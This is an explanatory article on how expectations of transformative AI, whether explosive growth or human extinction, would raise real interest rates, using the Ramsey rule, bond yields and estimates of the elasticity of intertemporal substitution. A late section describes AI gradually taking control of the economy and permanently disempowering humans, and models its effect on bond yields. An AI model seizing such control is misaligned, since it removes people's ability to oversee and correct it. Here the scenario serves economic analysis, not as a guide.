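# How expected growth from transformative AI would affect real interest rates today

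## Real interest rates, consumption smoothing and transformative AI

The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. It depends partly on what people expect of the future. People have little or no reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years or expect humanity to be extinct by then. When enough people think this way, saving falls and the real interest rate rises. Since 2023 several economists have applied this theory to artificial intelligence, because some forecasters expect AI to multiply the world's income within decades and others fear that it will kill everyone. If either belief is widespread, real interest rates should be high now. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, likewise start from the premise that such beliefs should affect even the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US government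 bonds.

### Real interest rates and the bonds that measure them

A one-year loan is enough to show what "real" means. In the example that the San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between the real interest rate and the nominal interest rate?* (2003) uses, a bank lends $100 at 8% and gets back $108 a year later. Over the same year prices rise by 5%, so goods that used to cost $100 now cost $105. Five of the bank's eight dollars of interest merely make up for the higher prices, and the bank can buy about 3% more than it could before. The 8% is the nominal interest rate and the 3% is the real one. (Subtraction is a slight shortcut: $108 divided by $105 gives a gain of 2.9%.)

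When the bank makes the loan, though, nobody knows what inflation will be. The real rate that lender and borrower have in mind is the nominal rate minus the inflation they expect, which an outsider cannot observe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, complain that most earlier research estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation, which can be very inaccurate. For example, in September 2023 US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead.

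Inflation-linked bonds avoid this difficulty. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else, and the payments on an inflation-linked bond rise with the price level, so the investor knows from the start what the return will be in goods. The US has sold such bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government adjusts the principal (the sum it owes) in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted amount. If an investor holds $1,000 of TIPS paying 2% a year and prices rise by 5%, the principal becomes $1,050 and a year's interest is $21, which buys almost exactly what $20 bought before.

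A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until maturity, when the borrower repays the principal. Yields and prices move in opposite directions. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, gives the example of a $1,000 bond that pays 3% a year. If market interest rates rise to 4% after one year, with nine years left to maturity, the bond's price falls to about $925, and a buyer at that price earns 4%. The relation is easiest to see in a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity. If $744 today buys a promise of $1,000 in ten years, in dollars of constant purchasing power, the ten-year real yield is 3%. If investors come to value money in ten years' time less and the price falls to $614, the yield rises to 5%.

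A 10-year real yield is the average yearly return over the next ten years, and a 30-year yield is the average over thirty. When no outstanding bond has exactly ten years left, the Treasury reads the figure off a curve drawn through the bonds that do exist. The US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Real Yield Curve Rates* gives values at 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. Maturity matters for AI because an economic boom that people expect in the 2050s would not affect the yield on a 5-year bond. If everyone were certain that yearly real rates would stay at 2% for two decades and then jump to 20% for the next decade, the 10-year yield would remain at 2% while the 30-year yield would be about 7.7%.

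Real yields can also be negative. In the autumn of 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. At that rate, a saver who holds the bond to maturity gets back roughly 30% of the purchasing power they put in.

Inflation-linked bonds are a good but imperfect measure of real interest rates. They are harder to sell quickly than ordinary government bonds, and TIPS guarantee that the final repayment will not be less than the original principal, even if prices fall. Investors may also want extra return for holding bonds for decades while real rates change. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be fairly small, and smaller than the errors from estimating inflation expectations.

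### Consumption smoothing and the limits of borrowing

Consumption smoothing means moving spending from times when people are richer to times when they are poorer. A medical student who lives on $15,000 a year and can count on earning $150,000 a year as a doctor would spend an extra $1,000 today on heating and decent food. In fifteen years, the same $1,000 would go on a slightly better holiday. Economists call the benefit from one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and for the student it is much higher now than it will be later. So the student borrows now and repays the loan from a doctor's salary. A fifty-year-old who saves for retirement is also smoothing consumption, by spending less now in order to spend more later.

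How much people smooth their consumption depends on the interest rate. The student may borrow freely at 3%, but at 30% it makes more sense to share a flat and wait.

The student can borrow only because somebody else, perhaps the fifty-year-old, consumes less than he earns this year and so leaves goods for the student to consume. A whole country can also borrow if foreigners will lend to it, as Norway did in the 1970s while it was developing its North Sea oil. But the world as a whole is a closed economy, with no outsiders to borrow from. The bread that people eat this year has to come from grain that exists this year, however large they expect the harvest of 2050 to be.

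If everyone expects to be richer at the same time, interest rates rise. Consider an island whose people live on grain that they cannot store. This year's harvest is 100 sacks, and everyone knows that next year's will be 200. At an interest rate of 2%, each islander would like to borrow grain now and repay it from next year's harvest, but nobody wants to lend. Would-be borrowers bid up the rate until each islander is content to eat just their share of this year's harvest. The islanders still eat 100 sacks this year, so the expected growth changes only the interest rate.

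Chow and colleagues assume in their basic model, as in the island example, that the path of consumption does not adjust. In reality, people can consume somewhat more now by building fewer factories and houses, which reduces the upward pressure on interest rates but leaves them with less later. Firms, however, may want to build more. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin pointed to technology companies that borrow heavily for data centres, including Meta, which raised about $27 billion in a single bond issue. Companies' demand for savings also pushes rates up, separately from households' reluctance to save.

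### Transformative AI, explosive growth and extinction

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. It means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on consequences, an AI system that greatly sped up scientific research would qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. "Artificial general intelligence", by contrast, means a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. The term "transformative AI" suits the study of interest rates because the size of the economic change matters there, rather than the design of the system.

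For the good outcome, economists in this debate use a figure from Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which calls growth of world output by 30% a year "explosive". The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two to three years and be almost fourteen times as large after a decade. Davidson illustrates the change with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring yearly output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster that halved world output would not count as explosive growth.

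Chow and colleagues split transformative AI into two cases. "Aligned" AI, whose goals match human values, raises world growth above 30% a year, while "unaligned" AI causes human extinction. These cases are deliberately extreme. They exclude, for example, AI that lifts growth from 3% to 5% and AI that causes a catastrophe most people survive. Halperin conceded in the Mercatus Center interview that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates because many other forces affect them. Andrews and Farboodi set a lower bar, calling AI transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through consumption or the risk of extinction.

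### The argument and its premises

With these terms the argument takes four steps. A "dollar" here always means a dollar of constant purchasing power.

1. AI will make people's future consumption far greater than it is today, or it may end humanity.
2. Either prospect lowers the value of a future dollar: a much richer person gains little from it, and a dead one gains nothing.
3. People therefore save less and try to borrow more.
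4. The real interest rate rises until the amount that people want to save again equals the amount that others want to borrow.

Interest rates today respond to what people expect, so transformative AI can raise them through consumption smoothing only if people anticipate it. If AI is about to transform the economy but nobody expects it, no one saves less and rates don't change. People also have to expect consumption to grow, not just output, because a boom that went entirely into building more data centres would give households no reason to spend their savings early.

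Critics have mostly questioned assumptions about the value of a future dollar. Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, observes that growth brings better and entirely new goods, not just more of the old ones. If a dollar in 2045 can buy things that no money can buy today, people may prefer to save, and interest rates could fall. This objection does not apply to the case where AI causes extinction, because no one would be alive to buy the new goods.

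Most of the reasoning is about a century old. Irving Fisher (1867–1947), whom the Richmond Fed's *Jargon Alert* counts among the first economists to look closely at how interest rates and inflation are related, explained the interest rate by people's impatience to spend and their opportunities to invest. He held that people with rising incomes are more impatient. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation ought to save, and economists later named the formula that ties the real interest rate to impatience and growth the "Ramsey rule". Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH*, an online essay published on 10 January 2023. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already contain all public information. They turned the essay into an academic paper that November and were still revising the paper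 in June 2026.

Their essay ran the argument backwards. Instead of asking what interest rates would do if people expected transformative AI, they looked at interest rates in order to find out what people expect. That takes one more premise, which is independent of the other four:

5. Bond prices reflect what people believe about AI.

Bond yields have an advantage over share prices as a sign of whether investors expect transformative AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might raise their value, so the same share price could reflect strong expectations of both or of neither. Both prospects push real interest rates up, but this means an observer could not tell from a high real yield which one investors expected.

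Yields were low. The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and although it had risen to 2.75% by the end of March 2026, it was still within the range of the past few decades. Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the low rates. Investors may think transformative AI is unlikely before the bonds mature, in which case their judgement is evidence that others should take into account. Or investors may be wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. Both explanations assume that the theory is sound. It is also possible that investors do expect transformative AI and price bonds accordingly, but yields stay low because expected riches do not reduce saving as the theory predicts, for instance because the people who buy government bonds do not expect the riches to come to them.

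## How expected growth raises the real interest rate

How much the real interest rate rises depends on how much richer people expect to become and how quickly marginal utility falls as they get richer. A two-year example with identical households shows how to calculate the rise.

### A two-year example

Each household receives 100 units of goods this year and 102 next year, and the goods do not keep. Because the households are all alike, economists can treat them as a single household that consumes the average income, which they call a representative agent. It can lend or borrow at the real interest rate r. It chooses its consumption this year, c₁, and next year, c₂, to make this sum as large as possible:

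ln c₁ + 0.99 × ln c₂

With the natural logarithm, ln, as the measure of utility, marginal utility falls as consumption rises. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/c to ln c, so a household that consumes 200 gains half as much from that unit as a household that consumes 100. The discount factor of 0.99 means households give next year's wellbeing slightly less weight than this year's, only because it comes later.

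As a group, the households have to consume 100 now and 102 next year, so the interest rate has to be one at which they don't want to shift consumption between the two years. A household that lends one unit gives up 1/100 of a unit of wellbeing now. Next year it receives 1 + r units, each worth 0.99/102 to it today. The gain equals the loss when 1 + r = 102/(0.99 × 100) = 1.0303, so the real interest rate is about 3%.

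Now suppose everyone learns that next year's income will be 130. At the old rate, two years' income is worth 100 + 130/1.0303, or 226.2 units of today's goods. A household with these preferences spends 1/1.99 of that, slightly more than half, in the first year. It therefore wants to consume 113.7 units now, which means borrowing 13.7 and repaying 14.1 next year. But nobody lends, just as on the island where everyone expected a larger harvest. As the interest rate rises, next year's income is worth less in today's goods, and households want to spend less now:

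| Real interest rate | Desired consumption this year | Desired borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 113.7 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 109.6 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 104.7 | 4.7 |
| 31.3% | 100.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.9 | −3.1 (lending) |

At a real interest rate of about 31%, each household is content to consume exactly what it has. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) give the standard reason that growth raises real rates, which is that households try to consume future income early. But they argue that good news about AI can also lower the yields on US government bonds through a different mechanism.

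### The Euler equation and the Ramsey rule

The comparison between lending one more unit and consuming it works for any utility function. Write u′(c) for the marginal utility of a household that consumes c, and β for its discount factor. If the household consumes one unit less today, it loses u′(c₁). It lends the unit and gets back 1 + r units next year. Each of these adds u′(c₂), which the household discounts by β. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, it pays to save more. But saving more makes today's consumption scarcer and next year's more plentiful, so the gap closes, and the household stops when

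u′(c₁) = β(1 + r) × u′(c₂)

This is the Euler equation. If next year's consumption is uncertain, the expected value of u′(c₂) takes the place of u′(c₂), and if the household may not live to see next year, β also includes its probability of survival. Rearranging gives the interest rate:

1 + r = u′(c₁) / (β × u′(c₂))

Whatever lowers next year's marginal utility relative to this year's therefore raises the rate. To get a number, economists usually assume that marginal utility is c to the power of −1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). With this form a 10% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by the same percentage for rich and poor alike, and σ = 1 gives the logarithm of the example. The equation becomes

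1 + r = (1/β) × (c₂/c₁)^(1/σ)

The last step is to take logarithms. For small rates, ln(1 + r) is close to r, and the logarithm of c₂/c₁ is close to the growth rate of consumption, g. With ρ for the rate of time preference, which is −ln β and equals 1% when β is 0.99, the result is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

With σ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used these numbers in their original essay, and pointed out that no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. (In the essay σ stands for the inverse of the EIS, so the same rule appears there as r = ρ + σg.)

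The Euler equation also applies to longer loans. For a 30-year bond, c₂ is consumption thirty years from now. If σ is 1 and people expect ordinary growth of 2% a year, a promise of $1,000 in thirty years sells for $408 today, a yield of 3%. If they expect to consume ten times as much by then as they do now, it sells for $74, a yield of about 9%. Andrews and Farboodi start from the general version, in which the price of a safe bond is the average of the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. Without uncertainty there is only one future state, and the factor is 0.074 when people expect tenfold consumption.

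Given consumption today, a bond's yield depends only on how much people expect to consume when it is repaid, not on the path to that level. A 30-year bond has the same yield whether growth speeds up gradually from now on or jumps in year 25, as long as people expect to be equally rich in year 30. AI forecasters disagree about whether the change will be slow or sudden, but for long bonds this matters less than the date by which people expect to be rich.

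The equation relates the real interest rate to growth but doesn't show which one causes the other to change. When a central bank raises nominal interest rates, the real rate also rises because wages and prices take time to adjust, and households cut their spending. A high real rate can therefore cause weak growth for a year or two. For this reason, Chow and colleagues limit their argument to long-term rates. Over a decade or more, wages and prices have time to adjust, and expected growth determines the real rate.

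### The elasticity of intertemporal substitution

The EIS is the percentage by which a household raises c₂/c₁ when 1 + r rises by 1%. If the interest rate goes from 3% to 4%, a household with a σ of 0.5 plans for its consumption to grow about half a percentage point faster, and one with a σ of 2 plans for about two points faster.

A household with a low σ wants almost the same consumption every year and needs a large reward to accept anything else, which is why σ is in the denominator of the Ramsey rule. If consumption is going to grow by 30% whatever anyone does, the interest rate has to be high enough to make people willing to consume less now than later. That growth lowers marginal utility by 12% if σ is 2, by 23% if σ is 1, and by 41% if σ is 0.5.

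With ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule then gives a real interest rate of 16% for σ = 2, 31% for σ = 1 and 61% for σ = 0.5. The rule uses a logarithmic approximation that is inaccurate when growth is this fast. The exact yearly rates are 15%, 31% and 71%, so the rule understates the effect when σ is low.

Economists disagree about σ by a factor of about twenty. Chow and colleagues observe that macroeconomists usually set it below 1 and finance researchers usually set it above 1. This is partly because a σ below 1 implies that good news about the economy would make shares in general fall, which many finance researchers find implausible. Shares would fall because faster growth would raise the interest rate by more than it raises the growth of dividends.

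Measuring σ is hard because interest rates and consumption both respond to the state of the economy. Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches*, avoided this problem by studying British mortgages. British banks charge a higher rate on the entire loan once it exceeds 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% or 85% of the home's value. For example, someone who borrows £162,000 against a £200,000 house, or 81% of its value, pays an interest rate almost half a percentage point higher than someone who borrows 80%, which adds roughly £800 a year. By borrowing £2,000 less, and so spending £2,000 less now, the owner avoids that charge for the two to five years until the initial rate runs out, which is a return of about 40% a year.

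The study covers more than 550,000 refinancing loans taken out between 2008 and 2014. The borrowers had already chosen their homes, so loan size reflected how much they wanted to spend now rather than how large a house they wanted. Loans clustered just below every threshold, which means that borrowers did respond. But many loans above 70% were not at a threshold. If σ were 1, there would have been none, and many borrowers would have cut their borrowing far enough to drop below several thresholds at once. A σ of about 0.1 fits the data best.

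Some borrowers may not have noticed the thresholds. Best and colleagues estimated how common this was from the loans just above each threshold, where hardly anyone who understood the terms would choose to borrow. After they corrected for it, their estimate of σ was still small.

Other methods give higher numbers. Best and colleagues report that Jonathan Gruber estimated about 2 from differences in the taxation of capital income, and that a meta-analysis by Tomáš Havránek found estimates centred on 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, relies on a related meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates by Havránek and co-authors. The mean estimate for the United States is 0.59, and the EIS tends to be higher in richer countries and in countries where more people own shares. The modellers chose about 0.67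 with rapid growth in mind.

Chow and colleagues also estimated σ indirectly, by comparing real interest rates with growth forecasts in many countries. On average, the real rate moved by 0.53 points for each point of expected growth, which implies a σ of about 1.9, though they put little weight on the exact figure. Andrews and Farboodi assume a risk aversion of 2, which implies a σ of 0.5 in the utility function used here.

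The table applies the Ramsey rule to each value, with ρ at 1% throughout.

| Basis for the value | σ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mortgages (Best and colleagues) | 0.1 | 21% | 301% |
| Corrected meta-analysis (Havránek) | 0.35 | 7% | 87% |
| Assumption of Andrews and Farboodi | 0.5 | 5% | 61% |
| Mean of US estimates (Havránek and co-authors) | 0.59 | 4% | 52% |
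| Assumption of *GATE* | 0.67 | 4% | 46% |
| Benchmark of Chow and colleagues | 1 | 3% | 31% |
| Interest rates and growth forecasts (Chow and colleagues) | 1.9 | 2% | 17% |
| Capital income taxes (Gruber) | 2 | 2% | 16% |

In the column for 2% growth, a σ of 0.1 gives a real interest rate of 21%, far above the rate in any rich country with ordinary growth. That σ can only be right if something else, such as precautionary saving, holds rates far down. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. Another possibility is that homeowners who refinance are unusually unwilling to shift their spending, and that the wealthier people who hold most financial assets have a higher σ. The link between the EIS and share ownership in the meta-analysis gives this some support.

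The benchmark of 1 is higher than most estimates from household behaviour. In that respect it is a cautious choice, because a lower σ would make the predicted rise in interest rates larger. The direction of the effect is the same for all positive values of σ.

The dispute matters more when economists try to infer expectations from yields. Suppose the 30-year real yield rises by one percentage point purely because people expect more growth. If σ is 2, they must expect growth to be two percentage points a year faster, which would make them 1.8 times as rich after thirty years as they would otherwise be. If σ is 1, they expect to be 1.35 times as rich, and if σ is 0.1, only 3% richer.

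### When people can consume more now

So far, consumption this year has been fixed, but in reality a society can consume more now by investing less. Suppose this year's harvest is 125 units per household, of which the household eats 100 and plants 25. Planting K units yields 10.3 × √K units next year, so each additional unit planted adds less than the previous one. When 25 units are planted, the last one adds 1.03 units to next year's crop, a return of 3%. The whole crop is 51.5 units and other income is 50.5, which add up to the 102 in the original example.

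Now AI adds 28 units to next year's other income. If households kept planting 25 units, they would consume 100 this year and 130 next year, and they would lend only at 31%. But planting the last unit earns just 3%, so they eat some of the seed instead, until they have cut planting from 25 units to 19. Consumption rises to 106 this year and comes to about 124 next year instead of 130. With less seed in the ground, the last unit planted returns 18%. The interest rate is also 18%, because nobody would lend for less than planting earns.

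The rate therefore rises by 15 points instead of 28. How much of the effect remains depends on how quickly the return on capital rises as capital becomes scarcer. If every unit planted returned 3% regardless of the number planted, households would plant 13.7 fewer units and eat them instead, and the interest rate would not change. At the other extreme, if people could not reduce investment at all, the rate would rise the full 28 points, to 31%. Any extra demand for capital from firms pushes the rate up further.

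Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, works with a full growth model in which households can save by owning capital. AI arrives at an uncertain date and raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. If AI leaves the distribution of labour income unchanged, the one-year interest rate before its arrival stays at about 3%. (Maresca's main result, a rate of 10% to 16%, comes from households competing for wealth because richer ones will control more of the AI.)

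A rate of 3% can be consistent with the Ramsey rule. A one-year loan made before AI arrives covers at most the first months of the boom, when consumption has had little time to grow, while a 30-year bond may cover decades of the boom.

### Borrowing from abroad

A small country can avoid the rise in interest rates by borrowing from foreigners. If only its own households expect an income of 130 next year, and the world interest rate is 3%, they can borrow the 13.7 units they want, consuming 113.7 now and 115.9 next year. The expected boom causes a trade deficit but does not change the country's interest rate. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models the effects of AI on developing economies and lets households borrow this way by trading one-period bonds on international markets.

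Foreigners can also supply capital for investment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that investors around the world will provide as much money as American technology companies want at a fixed rate of return. They use this assumption to calculate how large a jump in productivity would justify the companies' spending on data centres. Because the assumption fixes the rate of return, it can't be used to study how AI affects interest rates. For that question, they switch to a representative agent who consumes the whole economy's income.

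A large country falls in between. If the households expecting 130 make up a quarter of the world and the rest still expect 102, world income per household will be 109 next year. With logarithmic utility, the common interest rate is 109/(0.99 × 100) − 1, or about 10%. The optimistic quarter consumes 109.6 now. The others cut their consumption to 96.8 and lend the difference, because 10% is a good return for people whose incomes will hardly grow.

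If capital moves freely, an expected boom in one country raises interest rates everywhere, but by less than a worldwide boom would. The real yield on US bonds then depends on expected consumption worldwide, not just in the US.

### Separating patience from risk, and people who do not live forever

In the utility function behind the Ramsey rule, a single parameter, σ, sets both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk, since risk aversion equals 1/σ. Nothing in human psychology requires the two to be linked. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated them with recursive preferences, in which a person values today's consumption together with an estimate of how good the future will be, and adjusts that estimate for risk separately. Chow and colleagues cite work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda showing that the EIS still governs how growth affects the real rate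 under such preferences.

Wachter and Wachter calculate the effect for AI, setting the EIS to 1 and varying risk aversion from 1 to 6. In the case with the largest boom, AI already accounts for the whole economy, and each year there is a 4% chance of a breakthrough that almost doubles consumption. This adds about 3.7 points to expected yearly growth. If that growth were certain, the real rate would rise by the same amount. In their model it rises by about 2 points with a risk aversion of 1, half a point with 3, and less than a tenth of a point with 6. The rise is smaller when people are more risk-averse because they keep saving in case the breakthrough doesn't come.

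Overlapping generations are a more serious departure from the representative agent, who lives forever. An eighty-year-old who buys a 30-year bond will not live to see it mature and may care little about how rich people will be by then. The eighty-year-old cares about the price a younger person will pay for the bond, which depends on how much younger people want to save.

In the simplest model of this kind, each person lives for two periods, working in the first and living on savings in the second. With logarithmic utility, Chow and colleagues give the interest rate r as ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. An extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by one point, but it does so because the capital people have saved earns more when productivity is higher, rather than because people save less. Young people in this model save a fixed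 fraction of their wages, whatever growth they expect.

The link holds in these models because growth either lowers the marginal utility of future consumption or raises the return on capital. It can fail in other models. Andrews and Farboodi list several from the appendix to the June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper, including some models in which people judge their consumption against that of others, models with short-sighted consumers, and models in which growth keeps bringing new kinds of goods.

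## How a chance of human extinction raises the real interest rate

In the examples so far, every household was certain to be alive when its loans fell due. A chance of extinction before then raises the real interest rate by an amount that depends on how likely extinction is.

### Survival in the Euler equation

Let s be the probability that humanity survives until a loan falls due, so that the probability of extinction is 1 − s. The Euler equation, which holds when a household gains nothing by lending one more unit, becomes

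u′(c₁) = s × β(1 + r) × u′(c₂)

where β now covers only time preference. The household gives up a unit of consumption today for certain, but it enjoys the repayment only with probability s. (In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues use a single symbol, δ, first for the probability of death and then for the probability of survival. Here s always means survival.)

In the two-year example, households consume 100 units this year and 102 next year, and the real interest rate is 3.03%. If they learn that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out before next year, then 1 + r = 102/(0.99 × 0.99 × 100) = 1.0407, and the rate rises to 4.07%. With a 10% chance of extinction, the rate would be 14.5%.

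The yearly probability that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far, is the extinction hazard, h. With the same logarithmic approximation as before, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + h + g/σ

An extinction hazard h of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate, just as an extra point of time preference would. Because h is not divided by σ, the size of this effect, unlike that of growth, does not depend on how fast marginal utility falls. Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of death raises the real rate in every kind of model they looked at, including those in which expected growth has no effect.

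As with growth, the effect is smaller if people can consume more now by investing less. In the example with planting, a 10% chance of extinction leads households to plant about 22.5 units instead of 25, and the rate rises to about 9% rather than 14.5%.

### Long bonds and small probabilities

The yield on a bond that matures in T years depends on the probability s that humanity still exists in year T. The risk of extinction raises the yield by −ln(s)/T, the average yearly hazard over the life of the bond.

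| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield (points) | Rise in a 30-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.03 | 7.68 |

With ordinary growth, a bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years sells for $408. A 10% chance of extinction within that time lowers the price by a tenth, to $367. That is a large loss for the bondholder, but it raises the annual interest rate over the thirty years by only about a third of a percentage point, or slightly more with yearly compounding.

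Even a large chance of extinction can therefore have little effect on long-term yields. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If every bond investor expected a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.35 percentage points. It rose by more than three times as much between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Growth has a stronger effect. The chance of extinction would have to be about 82% to lower the price of a 30-year bond as much as a guaranteed tenfold rise in consumption would.

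Comparing yields across maturities can show when investors expect the danger. Suppose the entire 10% risk lies between ten and twenty years from now. The 10-year yield doesn't change, the 20-year yield rises by 0.53 percentage points, and the 30-year yield rises by 0.35. The 30-year yield rises less because the same risk is averaged over thirty years instead of twenty.

### One's own death and everyone's

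Economists first included survival probabilities in models of saving to study ordinary deaths. The standard treatment goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which weights the utility of consumption at each future date by the probability that the consumer is still alive. The s in the Euler equation likewise weights future utility by the probability that humanity survives.

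*On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) showed that the risk of death gives people no reason to spend sooner if they can buy fair insurance. Barro and Friedman also found this result in one of Yaari's cases. Böhm-Bawerk and Pigou had both thought that a high risk of dying should make a person impatient. If 100 people of the same age each pay $100 into a fund and one of them dies within the year, the 99 survivors receive $101.01 each, even at an interest rate of zero. The extra 1% makes up for the 1% chance of not being there to collect.

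Such a fund cannot work for extinction risk, because it gives the savings of the dead to the living, and extinction would leave nobody to receive them. Lenders can get their extra 1% only from borrowers, through a higher interest rate. Borrowers are willing to pay it because they will have to repay only if the world survives.

A second difference is that extinction also kills a person's heirs. A mother who cares as much about her children's spending as about her own has little reason to save less because she might die, since her children will inherit what she leaves. People who have insurance or children they want to provide for should therefore respond less strongly to their own risk of death than to an equal risk of extinction.

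### Disasters that people survive

By contrast, the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers the real interest rate, because people who fear it save more. The survivors would be poor, so each unit of goods would be worth more to them, which makes a bond that would still pay out more attractive to own.

In the two-year example, a 1% chance that next year's income will be 51 instead of 102 lowers the rate from 3.0% to 2.0%. With logarithmic utility, halving consumption doubles marginal utility, so this risk offsets an equal risk of extinction. If there is a 1% chance of each, the rate stays at 3.0%.

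With a lower elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ), a survivable disaster affects the interest rate more than an equally likely extinction does. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, models both, building on Thomas Rietz's 1988 use of rare disasters to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets. In the survivable disaster, output collapses but people still own their assets. Barro's examples of the end of the world are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision. A 1% yearly chance of the end of the world raises the safe interest rate by one percentage point, as an equal increase in time preference would. But a 1% yearly chance that output halves cuts the safe rate from 9.3% to 2.6%, because Barro sets σ at one third, so halving consumption makes marginal utility eight times as high.

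In Barro's model, a higher chance of a survivable disaster widens the gap between the expected return on shares and the return on safe bonds. The chance that the world ends has no effect on this gap, because the end of the world would wipe out the holders of both.

Survivable disasters are common enough to matter. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) counted 60 falls of at least 15% in output per person across 35 countries over the century, or 1.7 per country, with an average fall of 29%. Short-term government debt was safe during the Great Depression, as the theory requires, and earned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation while shares lost 15.3% a year. But it was not safe in the world wars, when holders in the countries with data lost an average of 9% a year in the first war and 18% a year in the second, mostly through inflation. Inflation-linked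 bonds would have protected them against rising prices, but not against a government that refused to pay.

### If people survive but lose control

AI could also take away people's power without killing them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow the common definition of existential risk, which includes cases where humans survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. They think this could happen without violence. Firms that keep slow human managers in charge would lose business to firms that hand decisions to AI, until people lost control of the economy and could not regain it. Extinction might follow much later, or not at all.

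How AI taking control would affect interest rates depends on how much people could then consume and whether anyone would still honour their bonds. For example, we can assume logarithmic utility and a 10% chance that AI takes control within thirty years, and compare human consumption under AI control with what it would have been otherwise.

| Under AI control | Change in the 30-year yield (points) |
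|---|---|
| Consumption halves, bonds pay in full | −0.32 |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay half | 0 |
| Consumption doubles, bonds pay in full | +0.17 |
| Bonds pay nothing | +0.35 |

The last figure is the same as for extinction, whatever happens to consumption. In Barro's 2005 model, which predates any application of this point to AI, a general loss of property rights has the same effect on asset prices as the end of the world. The reason for the higher yield differs, however. People who expect to survive but lose their bonds still care about the future and would like to save in a form that keeps its value. They want a higher yield on bonds because bonds have become unsafe. Gold or a Swiss bank account might have been safe in past wars, but it is hard to name an asset that would be safe from an AI that controls the economy.

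For the same reason, we can't use the survey's 10% directly as the value of s in the formula. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the 10% may include outcomes in which the yield would fall.

### Evidence on mortality and saving

No one has observed how a known extinction risk changes interest rates. The closest evidence concerns individuals, and most of it comes from a review by Chow and colleagues. In one of two studies from Malawi, Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the fact that AIDS treatment, which greatly lengthened lives, reached some areas earlier than others. Where treatment became available, people saved more and spent more on education. But healthier people can also work more, so some of the extra saving may have come from higher incomes rather than from expecting to live longer.

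Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem with an experiment. Many Malawians underestimated how long they would live, and the researchers gave some of them accurate information, which changed their beliefs but not their health. Those who learned that they could expect to live longer invested more in farming and livestock. This experiment is the closest individual-level evidence to the theory, in which expectations alone change saving.

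Research on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60, also suggests that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner, but it measures education rather than saving. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who found out at different ages that they carried the gene. Those who found out earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Savings can be left to family but a degree can't, so someone who expects to die young may skip college and still save. A study of falling maternal mortality in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953 has the same limitation. It found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

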